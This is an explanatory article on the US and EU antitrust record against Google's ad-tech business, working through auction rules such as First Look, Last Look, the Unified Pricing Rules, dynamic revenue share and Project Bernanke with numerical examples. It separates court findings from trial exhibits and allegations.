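# What the ad-tech antitrust record shows about auditing long-running automated auctions

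## How does an automated ad auction work, and what can each party see?

Websites earn much of their income from display advertising, the banners and boxes that appear beside or within a page. A publisher, the site's operator, can agree a price with an advertiser in advance. It can also auction each space to many advertisers when a reader opens the page, using software that completes the sale in a fraction of a second. Each auction sells one impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. The industry quotes prices per thousand impressions (CPM), so $8 CPM is 0.8 cents per impression.

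For more than a decade, Google has run the largest exchange for these auctions and supplied both the software most publishers use to manage their ad space and a main tool advertisers use to bid. It also changed how the auctions worked, sometimes without telling the bidders or the publishers. Antitrust suits in the United States and Europe have since made many of the details public, so Google is an unusually well-documented example of a general problem. People who trade for years in an automated auction have to trust its operator, the firm that runs the auction and can change how it works, and they have only their own records to check it with.

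### One impression, from page load to payment

Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan worked on Google's exchange when the company built it. Their paper, *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (2012), describes a sequence that runs from the reader's click to the finished page in a few hundred milliseconds. The steps below follow that sequence, with the publisher's own software added. The prices are illustrative, except for the exchange's 20% fee, which the federal court in Virginia found Google's exchange had long charged.

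1. A reader opens a page on a news site with one space for an ad. The page calls the publisher ad server, the software that decides which ad fills the space. Google's is DFP, short for DoubleClick for Publishers.
2. The ad server finds no advance contract that claims the space, so it offers the impression to an ad exchange, the marketplace that collects bids and runs the auction. Google's is AdX. With the offer go some facts about the page and the reader, and a floor price of $4 CPM, the lowest price at which the publisher will sell.
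3. The exchange describes the impression to several buying tools, the software that bids for advertisers. Google has two, Google Ads (AdWords in older documents) and DV360. The description of the reader that reaches the tools may differ from the one that the publisher supplied.
4. Each tool works out a bid. A shoe retailer would pay up to $11 CPM for this reader, and its tool adds a 10% mark-up to whatever it spends, so the tool enters $10. The tools of a bank and a hotel chain enter $8 and $5.
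5. The exchange picks the retailer as the winner and sets the price at $8, for reasons explained below.
6. The retailer's ad goes back to the page, and the reader sees it.
7. The retailer owes its tool $8.80, and the tool owes the exchange $8. The exchange keeps its take rate, the share of the price that goes to the exchange, which at 20% comes to $1.60. The publisher receives $6.40.

Of the $8.80 that the retailer spends per thousand impressions, the two intermediaries keep $2.40 (about 27%). The retailer spends less than one cent on each impression. Nobody audits a sale that small by hand, and a large exchange handles billions of them a day. Many publishers also collect bids from several exchanges before the ad server decides, a practice called header bidding. Google changed its own rules in response.

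### Second-price and first-price auctions

The $8 came from the second-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the floor, whichever is higher. AdX used this rule from its launch in 2009 until 2019, when Google moved it to a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid.

In an honest second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the impression is worth to it. Suppose the impression is worth $10 to the retailer after allowing for its tool's mark-up, and the best rival bid is $8. The retailer wins at $8 and gains $2 whether it bids $10 or $9, but if it bids $7 it loses the auction and misses that gain. If the best rival bid is $12 instead, a bid of $10 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of $13 wins at $12, which is $2 more than the impression is worth. Because the retailer's own bid decides only whether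 it wins, and other bids and the floor set the price, bidding less than the impression is worth cannot lower the price and can only lose impressions worth buying. The retailer doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do, which is the rule's main attraction for a firm that bids millions of times a day.

The argument fails if the operator uses the winner's bid to set the price. An operator that saw the $10 bid and then raised the floor to $9.90 would collect $9.90, so the retailer would do better to bid less than its true value.

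Under the first-price rule, if the retailer bid its true value it would win, pay $10 and gain nothing, even with an honest operator. It therefore has to bid less than the impression is worth, which is called bid shading, and how much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. In the textbook case, there is no floor, each of the three bidders knows only its own value, and all values between zero and some common maximum are equally likely. If the two rivals each bid two-thirds of their own value, the retailer's chance of beating both with a bid of b is proportional to b². Its expected gain is then proportional to (10 − b) × b², which is largest when b is $6.67, two-thirds of its own value. The same reasoning applies to the rivals, so all three are doing the best they can against each other. The bids are $6.67, $5.33 and $3.33, and the retailer still wins but pays $6.67 instead of the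 $8 it would pay under the second-price rule.

On other draws the difference is reversed, and under these assumptions the two rules bring in the same revenue on average. But winners can check the operator much more easily in a first-price auction, because the bill must match their own bid. In a second-price auction, the bill depends on a number the winner never sees.

Mansour and colleagues considered a first-price rule for AdX. Its practical advantage was that the exchange would need to know only the best bid from each buying tool. They rejected it because first-price auctions have well-known instability problems.

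### When one buying tool carries two of the bids

Keeping the second-price rule created a problem for the designers, because an advertiser's tool can see bids that the exchange can't. Suppose the retailer and the bank use the same tool, while the hotel chain uses another. If each tool sends only its best bid, the exchange sees $10 and $5, and the retailer's tool wins at $5. The tool can then truthfully tell the retailer that the second-highest bid was $8, charge $8 plus its mark-up, and keep the extra $3. After the exchange takes its 20%, the publisher receives $4.00, instead of the $6.40 it would have received if the exchange had seen the $8 bid.

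The answer that Mansour and colleagues built into AdX was a voluntary one. Each tool sends its best bid and may add an optional bid, which is meant to be the next-best bid among its own clients. The winning tool then pays whichever is highest of three amounts:

price = max(best bid from any other tool, the winner's optional bid, the publisher's floor)

If a tool enters $8 as its optional bid, the price returns to $8, but if it leaves the field empty, it pays $5. Either way, the retailer's records show that it bid $10, that it won, and that its tool charged it on the basis of $8. The designers acknowledged that when a tool pockets the difference, the auction looks to its clients exactly like a true second-price auction, and they go on bidding truthfully. The designers considered showing advertisers the exchange's price for every impression, which would have exposed the gap, but rejected the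 idea, partly because it would have alienated the ad networks, the intermediaries that ran the buying tools.

They defended the arrangement by arguing that the publisher would lose little. They assumed that the bidders were spread at random over k tools of equal size. The second-highest bidder then shares a tool with the winner one time in k, and an empty field can lower the price only in those cases. The average loss is therefore at most 1/k of the second-highest bid, or a tenth with ten tools. It is usually much smaller, because the third-highest bid is seldom far below the second. With n bids drawn evenly from a range, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/(k × n).

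That calculation is sound for a market of many similar tools, and the paper includes the condition that no network should be too large a fraction of the market. By the same reasoning, the publisher can lose more when one tool is large. If a single tool carries 60% of the bidders and wins, the second-highest bidder is also its client 60% of the time, and the ceiling on the publisher's loss rises to 60% of the price. The most prominent user of the optional bid was Google's own AdWords. According to the paper, AdWords used it honestly, to reproduce on AdX the second-price auction it had promised its advertisers.

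In the 2012 design, AdX added no floor of its own and relied on the publisher's floor. The designers feared that extra floors would leave more impressions unsold and send publishers to other sales channels.

### Who sees what

The table lists what each party normally learns in a second-price sale, using the original example of three advertisers on three separate buying tools.

| Fact about the sale | In the example | Winning advertiser and its tool | Losing advertisers and their tools | Publisher | Operator |
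|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bids | $10, $8, $5 | Own bid only | Own bid only | No | All of them |
| Win or loss | The retailer wins | Yes | Yes, its own loss | Sees which ad ran | Yes |
| Price charged to the buyer | $8.00 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Floor | $4.00 | No | No | The floor it set | The floor actually applied |
| Payout to the publisher | $6.40 | No | No | Yes, often only as a daily or monthly total | Yes |
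| Exchange's fee on this impression | $1.60 | No | No | No | Yes |

The advertiser can confirm that it paid no more than its bid, but not that anybody bid $8. The publisher can confirm that its payout was no lower than its floor allows, but it cannot tell a sale at $8 with a 20% fee from a sale at $9 with a fee of nearly 29%, because it receives $6.40 from both. A publisher and an advertiser who matched their records of the same impression could work out the fee by subtraction. They rarely have the means or the occasion to do so, because each deals with its own intermediary and neither normally knows the other's terms.

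An exchange that owns no other part of the chain also has a limited view, as the case of the shared buying tool showed. Google could see most of the chain because it ran products at every stage: DFP for publishers, AdX as the exchange, and Google Ads and DV360 for advertisers. The Virginia court found that DFP had roughly nine-tenths of the worldwide market for publisher ad servers, and that AdX had more than half of the market for ad exchanges. Both figures cover open-web display advertising, which is ads on ordinary websites rather than on social networks or in apps. The court also found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). It did not accept the government's proposed third market, for the networks through which advertisers buy ads, so it made no finding of monopoly on the buying side.

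### The proceedings

Most of what outsiders know about these auctions comes from five sets of legal proceedings.

- The federal ad-tech case in Virginia began in January 2023, when the Department of Justice and several states sued Google, and after a 15-day trial in September 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. In September 2026 she ordered changes to Google's conduct but neither a sale of AdX nor publication of DFP's auction code, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.
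- Texas and a group of other states filed their own ad-tech case in December 2020, which adds claims of deception under state law to the antitrust claims.
- The federal search case in Washington concerns Google's search engine and the ads beside its results; the court there had already found Google to be a monopolist, so that the Virginia ruling was the second such finding within a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* noted.
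- The European Commission's case AT.40670 covers much of the same ad-tech conduct as the Virginia case and led to a fine of €2.95 billion in September 2025, and the Commission took the view that only a sale of part of Google's services would cure the problem, a contrast with the American outcome that Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, draws out.
- Publishers, advertisers and rival ad-tech firms have brought private suits for damages, many of them in federal court in New York.

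### Four grades of evidence

These proceedings have produced facts of very different standing, and accounts of the affair often run them together. Four labels keep them apart.

A fact is *found* when a court or regulator has weighed the evidence and stated the fact in a decision. In an American civil case, that means the judge thought it more likely than not. A higher court can still overturn a finding, and the Virginia case may not be over. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported in September 2026 that the government had kept open the option of appealing the refusal to order a breakup.

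An *exhibit* is a document in the trial record, such as an internal email, a launch plan or a slide deck, on which the court made no finding. It is good evidence of what an employee wrote at the time but weaker evidence of what the software later did, since companies shelve plans and engineers misremember numbers.

A claim is *alleged* when it appears in a complaint, which one side's lawyers wrote before anyone had tested it. In announcing its victory in Virginia, the Department of Justice reports the court's holding on monopoly and, a few lines later, says that Google subverted competition for over 15 years, in part through "anticompetitive auction manipulation." The department qualifies the second statement with the words "as alleged in the complaint," so it is not part of the ruling.

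*Google's account* covers the company's blog posts, help pages and court filings, its employees' testimony, and papers by its researchers. It includes the 2012 description of the AdX auction, which draws on inside knowledge of the system and openly explains how a buying tool could exploit it. However, no outsider had checked that the software ran as described.

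## Which auction rules favoured Google's own exchange?

Judge Brinkema (2025), in *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*, made findings on three of the rules that most plainly favoured AdX over other exchanges: First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules. Google built all three into DFP. They were not secret, but most publishers who disliked them kept using DFP.

### First Look

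Under First Look, DFP offered every impression to AdX before any other exchange. AdX collected live bids from advertisers who knew which page and what sort of reader they were bidding for, while rival exchanges had to fix their prices in advance, without that information. If the best AdX bid met the publisher's floor price, AdX won the impression, even if another exchange had offered more. In the court's example, AdX offers $1.07 per thousand impressions and wins, although two other exchanges are offering $1.10 and $1.08. The publisher loses three cents per thousand impressions, and the impression goes to an advertiser who was not the highest bidder.

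A publisher could have blocked that sale by setting a floor of $1.09, but only if it had known what the other exchanges would pay. DFP closed the sale before checking their offers, so the publisher could not see the better price from the transaction.

First Look was part of Dynamic Allocation, the system that let AdX bid live inside DFP. Bitton and Lewis (2020), in a report Google submitted to the Australian competition regulator, credit that system to DoubleClick, the ad-server company Google bought in 2008. Brinkema gave no start date for First Look, but it was in force by 2011. That year, Google's staff worried that Admeld, which helped publishers choose among sources of ads, could stop Google from enforcing it. Google bought Admeld the same year and shut down the feature that passed AdX's live prices to other companies' ad servers.

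Publishers knew that AdX went first, and some large ones complained. They couldn't switch the feature off, even if they wanted to rank another exchange higher. Google's staff knew the advantage of going first. AdExchanger's *Thanks To The DOJ, We Now Know What Google Really Thought* describes an April 2015 exhibit, a slide headed "Why first look is crucial." According to the slide, the first buyer gets the readers with the most valuable cookies (the browser files that identify them), while later buyers get what others have turned down.

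### Header bidding, the publishers' workaround

By early 2014 AdX was winning 53% of the inventory that DFP put up for auction. Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code in the page's header collects live bids from the other exchanges. The publisher enters the best bid in DFP as a floor that AdX has to beat. In the First Look example, the $1.10 offer becomes the floor and AdX's $1.07 no longer wins.

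Large publishers had widely adopted header bidding by 2015. Brinkema found that it raised their revenue dramatically, and the writer of an internal Google email called it a "no-brainer" for them. The increase gives some idea of how much the old arrangement had cost publishers, though part of the increase came from rivals bidding live instead of at fixed prices.

Google declined to enter AdX in header-bidding auctions. It built an alternative inside DFP, which it tested from 2016 as Exchange Bidding and launched fully in 2018 as Open Bidding. Rival exchanges could bid live within Google's system, but Google charged a 5% fee on their bids and required them to share their bid data. It also barred them from submitting bids from their own buying tools.

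First Look has no clear end date in the court's account. Header bidding cancelled its effect for publishers who adopted the practice. In 2019, Google introduced a single auction in which all bidders compete at once, so none could have a right of first refusal.

### Last Look

Header bidding gave AdX a different advantage. The best outside bid entered DFP as a floor, so AdX had that number before it set its own price, whereas the other exchanges had bid without knowing what price AdX would set.

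Brinkema illustrated the effect of Last Look with an example in which an AdX advertiser was willing to bid $1.50 CPM and the best outside bid was $1.00. In her example, AdX would win a sealed auction and pay the publisher $1.50. With Last Look, it could win by bidding $1.01, so the publisher would receive $0.49 less.

Google's *Proposal* (2016), an exhibit from December of that year, describes the pricing rule. If AdX won, it paid the second-highest of all the bids, but if another exchange won, it paid its own bid. AdX's buyers therefore had the advantage of a second-price auction while everyone else competed under first-price rules.

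The publisher could therefore lose at most $0.49 in the court's example. An advertiser bidding blind in a first-price auction would shade its bid, perhaps to $1.25, which would cut the loss to $0.24. A second AdX advertiser bidding $1.40 would also have reduced the loss by raising the price to that amount under AdX's second-price rule. Rivals were at a disadvantage in either case, because they had to shade their bids while an AdX advertiser could bid its full value and pay only what it took to win. Google also used its knowledge of the outside bid to vary AdX's fee from one impression to the next.

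Last Look arrived with header bidding, and the ad industry soon knew about it. In 2016 a Google employee proposed giving it up within Exchange Bidding, at an estimated cost of 4% to 5% of AdX's revenue, and cited press coverage of rivals' complaints. AdExchanger's *Google Removes Its ‘Last-Look’ Auction Advantage* reported in March 2017 that Google had made the change, and a Google product director, Jonathan Bellack, confirmed it. Despite the broad headline, the change applied only to Exchange Bidding, which was still in testing. Google kept Last Look over bids that arrived through header bidding until it moved to a first-price auction. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* reported that this move was due by the end of 2019.

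Google's staff estimated that giving it up entirely would reduce revenue by 21% for Google's display ads and 9% for DV360, or 14% for the two together. The estimate appears in a mostly redacted position paper that AdExchanger found among the unsealed documents.

Publishers could partly remedy this by setting a higher floor for AdX than for anyone else. Suppose the outside bid is $1.00 and the publisher sets AdX's floor at $1.30. If the AdX advertiser would pay $1.50, AdX now pays $1.30 instead of $1.01. If the advertiser would pay only $1.20, the outside bidder wins at $1.00 and the publisher loses one cent. Digiday's *‘It’s a shakedown’* reported in 2019 that publishers typically set higher floors for Google. Brinkema found that Google knew about the practice and about two other motives for it. Publishers wanted to depend less on Google, even at some cost in revenue, and to keep out low-quality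 ads, which were more likely to come from small advertisers using Google Ads.

### The Unified Pricing Rules

Google withdrew Last Look in the same set of changes that took away the publishers' remedy, which was to set a higher price floor for AdX. The Unified Pricing Rules of 2019 barred publishers using DFP from setting a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges, or for Google Ads than for other buying tools. Publishers could still set higher floors for rival exchanges and buying tools than for Google's.

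Google presented the two changes as parts of one simplification. According to an internal document that Brinkema quoted, the AdX team saw the withdrawal as a chance to "significantly limit" publishers' freedom to set different price floors for different buyers. She treated this as strong evidence of the rules' purpose.

Separate floors still mattered in a first-price auction. Suppose AdX's best bid is $1.20 and the best rival bid is $1.10. With a floor of $1.30 for AdX and $1.00 for everyone else, the rival wins, and the publisher gives up ten cents to preserve another source of income. With a single floor of $1.00, AdX wins and the publisher earns more on that impression. On other impressions the publisher may earn less, because an AdX advertiser willing to pay $1.50 no longer has to bid at least $1.30 and can bid lower. Andrew Buckman of the ad-tech firm Sublime told Digiday at the time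 that Google might pay less for the impressions it bought and might also buy more of them.

Google presented the rules to publishers at a meeting in New York on 18 April 2019. Google recorded the meeting, and government lawyers played parts of the recording at the trial, as AdExchanger's *DOJ vs. Google, Day Four* reported. Stephanie Layser, then at News Corp, objected that publishers were losing control of their pricing and asked whether Google would let advertisers on Google Ads compete in header bidding. Rahul Srinivasan, the product manager presenting the rules, promised to get back to her, and testified five years later that he didn't believe he had. He also testified that Google had expected some publishers to be upset. After further meetings, Google let publishers set lower floors for particular advertisers and different floors for different ad formats, but it kept the ban on higher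 floors for AdX.

Brinkema found that the rules increased the impressions AdX won and the revenue it received, and reduced both for other exchanges. In the same package, Google pledged to give publishers reports on all the bids for their ads and to tell buyers what price would have won (The Drum, 2019). Publishers could read the rules, but Google did not share its figures on how business moved between AdX's buyers and other exchanges. AdExchanger describes an August 2019 email, sent after spending through the rival exchange Rubicon had fallen, in which a Google product manager warned colleagues that any information about this movement was "extremely sensitive" and should stay inside the company.

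The Unified Pricing Rules were still in force in May 2025, when Google (2025) offered in its remedies proposal to withdraw them and not to rebuild First Look or Last Look. Government lawyers thought a list of banned practices would not be enough. In a slide shown to the court, the Department of Justice compared Google's conduct to a game of Whack-a-Mole, listing First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules, followed by a row of question marks. The court nevertheless chose remedies aimed at conduct, which the Department of Justice (2026) welcomed as substantial relief.

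### Why publishers stayed with DFP

Google Ads placed bids for millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses that no other tool reached. Google let it bid almost exclusively on AdX. From 2015 some campaigns could bid on other exchanges, but those exchanges supplied only about 3% of the impressions bought through Google Ads. AdX sent live bids only to DFP, so a publisher that left DFP lost effective access to those advertisers. Google offered publishers on other ad servers a substitute, AdX Direct, but it had no live bids and brought in less than 2% of AdX's revenue.

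Switching ad servers was also hard in itself. Publishers almost always run only one, because two would slow their pages and make it difficult to forecast how much ad space they had to sell. A publishing executive testified that his company's switch had taken a year. Other ad servers let publishers set a different floor for each exchange, yet DFP kept 99 of its 100 largest publisher customers after Google imposed its restrictions.

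In an internal projection that Brinkema cited, Google's staff estimated that AdX would lose 20% to 30% of its publishers, and DFP would lose 20%, if Google ended AdX's exclusive access and let Google Ads bid on rival exchanges.

### Google's defence

Google argued that First Look and Last Look brought publishers more revenue. Brinkema agreed that live bidding by AdX had raised publishers' revenue substantially, but the government had objected to the preference for AdX over other exchanges, not to live bidding. She found that this preference left publishers with less revenue than a fair auction would have.

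Paul Milgrom, Google's leading expert on auctions, won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on them. He told the court that the government's case rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of how these auctions worked, according to Koenig (2024), in *Google Expert Targets DOJ's Ad Tech 'Mistakes And Omissions'*. On Last Look, he argued that a publisher using header bidding could choose not to ask AdX for a bid, so it would ask only when doing so raised its revenue. This holds for a single impression, because a publisher already offered $1.00 gets at least $1.00 if it calls AdX, and perhaps $1.01 or more.

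Brinkema called this a "Hobson's choice" because no large publisher could do without AdX. Milgrom compared Last Look with a sale that left AdX out, while the court compared it with a sale in which AdX had to bid blind like everyone else. The court's comparison is the better test of whether the rule favoured AdX, although it doesn't establish how much publishers lost overall.

Google defended the Unified Pricing Rules as a simplification. Srinivasan testified that some publishers had set hundreds or thousands of price floors for particular buyers and were unintentionally filtering out good bids, AdExchanger reported. He added that floors matter less when the winner pays its own bid. These are real problems, but they don't explain why publishers could still set higher floors for rivals than for AdX, an asymmetry Brinkema emphasized. She cited less evidence that the rules reduced publishers'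 revenue than that they moved business to AdX. The Daily Mail was the only publisher she named as earning less per impression.

### Liability for tying and exclusion

Brinkema held that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, in two ways, neither of which depended on Google having hidden anything. First, it used its power over AdX to force publishers to take DFP, by making AdX's live bids available only to publishers who used both. Second, it used its two monopolies to impose rules that made it harder for publishers to deal with rival exchanges, which entrenched those monopolies. These rules included First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules. Without monopoly power, she wrote, First Look "might have been a permissible design choice."

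Google's main legal argument was that a company may choose whom it does business with. Judge Leonie Brinkema answered that this freedom covers refusing to deal with competitors but does not extend to conditions that a monopolist imposes on its own customers. Although Project Poirot also helped AdX by lowering DV360's bids on other exchanges, she did not count it among the unlawful practices, because the evidence suggested that it was a reasonable way to protect advertisers from exchanges running unfair auctions.

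Publishers' understanding of the rules was no defence, because the harm lay in taking away their choices. The claims of concealment were made in other suits. In the New York litigation, Castel (2024) held it plausible that Google had fraudulently concealed the anticompetitive effects of Enhanced Dynamic Allocation, a later version of DFP's system for choosing between AdX and other buyers. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not find that concealment had occurred.

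## How did Google adjust fees, bids and floors one impression at a time?

Publishers could read the Unified Pricing Rules and argue with Google about them. They had no such chance when Google launched three other programmes from 2013 onwards, because these worked inside the auction. What a publisher earns from a second-price sale depends on three numbers:

payout = (1 − take rate) × max(second-highest bid, floor)

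Dynamic revenue share varied the take rate, Project Bernanke altered the bids, and Reserve Price Optimization raised the floor.

Much of the public detail comes from Google's opponents. Texas and its fellow states set out their allegations about all three practices in *Plaintiff States' Response in Opposition to Google LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a brief defending their deception claims. It quotes Google's internal documents, but the states' lawyers chose the quotations. Of the three practices, the Virginia court held only dynamic revenue share against Google.

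### Dynamic revenue share

Under dynamic revenue share (DRS), AdX took less than its usual 20% fee when that would win a sale it would otherwise lose, and more when it could win even with the higher fee.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the winner pays its own bid. An AdX advertiser bids $9.50 for an impression with a floor of $8, which is the best offer from another exchange. With a 20% fee, AdX can offer the publisher only $7.60, so it loses. With a 15% fee, it can offer $8.08 and wins, and Google gives up 48 cents of its usual fee.

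On the next impression, an advertiser bids $10 and has no competition. AdX takes 25%, so the publisher receives $7.50 instead of $8.00. Over the two sales, Google keeps $3.92 of the $19.50 that the advertisers pay, or 20.1%. Even a publisher that knew both totals would see nothing unusual in the average.

With a fixed fee, the publisher would have sold the first impression to the other exchange for $8 and the second through AdX for a payout of $8, earning $16.00 instead of $15.58. Adjusting the fee for each impression raises Google's income from $2.00 to $3.92, and the other exchange loses its sale. But if the $8 floor is only the publisher's own minimum, and no other buyer has offered that much, the first impression would have gone unsold with a fixed fee, and the adjustment earns the publisher $7.58 more.

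With Last Look, AdX already knew the best outside bid, so Google could target its discounts. In the example, a fee of 15.7% would have left the publisher $8.01, enough for AdX to win. PubMatic, a rival exchange suing Google for damages, says in its *Complaint* (2025) that Judge Brinkema found DRS compounded the effects of Last Look by letting AdX outbid other exchanges by as little as one cent. According to PubMatic, she also found that DRS was among the acts by which Google gained or kept its monopolies.

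In August 2017 Martin Pál, a Google engineer and research scientist, wrote in an email that DRS let AdX "pay high and win" when AppNexus, a rival exchange, bid high, and pay less when it bid low. AdExchanger's *DOJ vs. Google, Your Day Three Download* reported the email, which was an exhibit in the Virginia trial.

### How Google introduced DRS, and the "truthful" version

The states allege in their brief that Google began enrolling publishers in DRS in 2014 without telling them and had enrolled all of them by the autumn of 2015, but elsewhere in the brief they date the launch to after 2015. In the summer of 2016, Google announced a "revenue share-based optimization", saying it would increase publishers' yield. It eventually told publishers that it sometimes discounted its fee. According to the State of Texas, it did not tell them that it treated each discount as a debt to recover through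 fees above 20% on later impressions.

According to the states, Google argues that the 2016 announcement told publishers about the programme and that DRS harmed nobody. The states allege that DRS reduced publishers' revenue overall. They also argue that they don't have to prove a loss, because state consumer law lets a government act against a deceptive practice without showing that anyone relied on it or was harmed by it. The Texas case could therefore end in a ruling on deception without determining how much publishers gained or lost.

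DRS also weakened the main attraction of a second-price auction. The states quote an internal remark that it "makes the auction untruthful." The worked example shows one way this could happen. At a 20% fee, a bid would have to reach $10 to leave the publisher $8. An advertiser who bids between $8 and $10 wins only because Google cuts the fee. If the advertiser then pays its own bid, it has a reason to bid less. It could save a dollar by bidding $8.50 instead of $9.50 and still win, because AdX could cut its fee to just under 6%.

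Google introduced what it called "truthful DRS" at a date that AdExchanger does not give. R. Ravi, a computer scientist who testified for the government, explained that Google used machine learning to choose between no fee and its usual 20%, charging the 20% if the software predicted that AdX would still win. In the example, the advertiser would have to beat $8 with no fee or $10 with the full fee. Its own bid would no longer affect the price, but only if the software made its prediction without using that bid. If the prediction depends on the advertiser's earlier bids, bidding less today may still lower the price it has to beat later.

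The states allege that DRS continued until at least 2019, the year AdX moved to first-price auctions.

### Google researchers' case for a variable fee

*Dynamic Revenue Sharing*, a 2017 paper by Balseiro, Lin and three colleagues, works out the mathematics of a fee that has to stay within its limit only on average. Three of the five worked at Google, and a fourth did the research as an intern there.

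In the model, selling an impression on the exchange costs the publisher c, the value of its best alternative use of the space. The exchange has promised to keep no more than a share α of what buyers pay. The simplest way to cover the publisher's cost and keep that promise on every sale is to set the floor at c / (1 − α). If c is $8 and α is 20%, the floor is $10, and the exchange turns away every buyer who would pay between $8 and $10.

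Their alternative applies both limits to the total over many auctions. When a buyer pays x, the publisher receives

payment = (1 − μ) × c + μ × (1 − α) × x

where μ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the exchange estimates from past auctions. Suppose that μ is 0.5 and that two buyers pay $9 and $11. The publisher receives $7.60 from the first sale and $8.40 from the second. The exchange keeps 15.6% of one price and 23.6% of the other, which comes to exactly 20% of the total. The publisher's $16 exactly covers its cost of $8 for each impression, although the first sale on its own falls short.

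Under the simple rule, only the $11 sale would have gone through. The exchange would have kept $2.20 instead of $4.00 and paid the publisher $8.80 instead of $16.00. The publisher would also have kept another use of its space worth $8, for a total of $16.80. So although the exchange's payout to the publisher nearly doubled, the publisher ended up $0.80 worse off.

Balseiro and colleagues tested their policies on real bids from a major exchange. They sampled two days of auctions from 20 large publishers, using the first day to set the policies and the second to evaluate them. The table shows how the policies performed relative to the simple rule when the maximum fee was 25%.

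| Policy | Exchange's profit | Payout to publishers | Impressions sold | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the fee on some sales, never exceed 25% on any sale | +1.64% | +2.97% | +1.07% | 24.76% |
| Keep within 25% over the whole period | +9.55% | +9.57% | +10.71% | 25.00% |
| Keep within 25% of the running total at every moment | −1.00% | +2.16% | −18.51% | 24.41% |

The exchange gained far more when it could recover its discounts later, because that let it sell more impressions. The paper estimates that a 1% gain was worth tens of millions of dollars a year to an exchange with revenue in the billions. The payout column, like the $16.00 in the example, counts what the exchange paid publishers but not what they gave up by selling the additional impressions there, so a 9.57% increase in payout doesn't mean publishers gained 9.57%.

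The simulation also treated bids as fixed and assumed that publishers reported their costs honestly, but a publisher that learned of the policy might raise its floors. In the paper, Google researchers describe what a variable fee could do, and the policies they tested may differ from the code that AdX ran.

### Project Bernanke

Mansour and colleagues had pointed out that a buying tool could withhold its second-highest bid from AdX and keep the difference. The states allege that Google Ads began withholding such bids in 2013, but used the money to win other auctions for its clients. Google's staff called the programme Project Bernanke, after Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, which had created money to buy assets after the 2008 financial crisis. AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* attributes the name to the fund the programme created to subsidise bids.

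Two example auctions show how the money moved, ignoring fees. In auction A, two of Google Ads' clients bid $10 and $8, and an advertiser using another buying tool bids $7. Google Ads drops the $8 bid, so AdX sets the price at $7, but Google Ads still charges the winning client $8 and keeps the $1 difference. In auction B, Google Ads' only client bids $6, and the other tool's advertiser again bids $7. Google Ads raises its client's bid above $7, wins at a price of $7, charges the client $6 and uses the $1 from auction A to cover the rest.

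| | Honest second-price auction | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| A: winner | Google Ads' client at $10 | Google Ads' client at $10 |
| A: winner pays | $8 | $8 |
| A: publisher receives | $8 | $7 |
| B: winner | Rival at $7 | Google Ads' client at $6 |
| B: winner pays | $6 | $6 |
| B: publisher receives | $6 | $7 |
| Publisher's total | $14 | $14 |
| Spending through Google Ads | $8 | $14 |

Google Ads doesn't need the rival's bid in auction B to set its own. If it enters $7.50, the second-price rule sets the price at $7. It only has to keep total subsidies from exceeding total savings across many auctions.

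The states' account of the charges matches auction A. They allege that Google charged the winner as if the second-highest bid were still in the auction and paid the publisher based on the third-highest bid. AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue* reports that advertisers paid based on the highest bid, which would make the charge $10 instead of $8, but the states do not allege that.

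They allege that the pool subsidised bids in auction B that would otherwise have lost, but they do not say what the winner paid. In the example, the client pays $6 because that is the most it agreed to pay. On that assumption, an advertiser who values the impression at exactly $6 gains nothing by winning it, and would do better to bid $5.50 if Google Ads would still make up the difference.

### Who lost money under Bernanke?

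In auction A, the client pays $8, as the announced second-price rule requires, because another advertiser bid that amount. AdTech Explained suggests that the programme overcharged some advertisers, but in this auction it is the publisher who gets less than the rule promised. The publisher's loss depends on the gap between the second and third bids. In an example from AdTech Explained, Google Ads submits bids of $20 and $16, and another tool bids $10. After AdX's 20% fee, the publisher receives $8.00 instead of $12.80, a loss of 37.5%.

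Publishers can recover the money in auctions like B, and some can gain. Suppose auction B has no rival and a $7 floor. Without Bernanke, the $6 bid fails and the impression goes unsold. With it, the publisher receives $7, so its total from the two auctions rises from $8 to $14.

A 2014 internal Google exhibit puts Bernanke's effect at 6.5% more revenue and 8.8% more payout to publishers overall. The states allege Google found that the programme could cut a given publisher's revenue by more than 40%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because total payouts can rise while particular publishers lose heavily. AdTech Explained, relying on the complaint, considered the effect on publishers' total revenue unclear.

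The advertisers who bid against Google Ads complain that they lost auctions in which they had made the highest genuine bid. The states allege that in its first year, Bernanke raised the win rate of Google's small advertisers in AdX auctions by 20% and added $230 million to AdX's annual revenue.

### Later versions of Bernanke

According to AdTech Explained's summary of the allegations, the original programme kept a separate pool for each publisher. Google withheld money from a publisher in auctions like A and eventually returned it to the same publisher in auctions like B, as in the table.

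Under a version called Global Bernanke, Google combined the pools of different publishers. If auctions A and B now belong to different publishers, A's publisher receives $7 instead of $8, and B's receives $7 instead of $6. The total is still $14, but $1 has moved from A's publisher to B's. Google allegedly used the combined pool to raise bids that would otherwise have fallen below a publisher's floor. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the states' amended suit described a 2015 version in which Google dropped second-highest bids, pooled the money and used it to inflate its own clients' bids.

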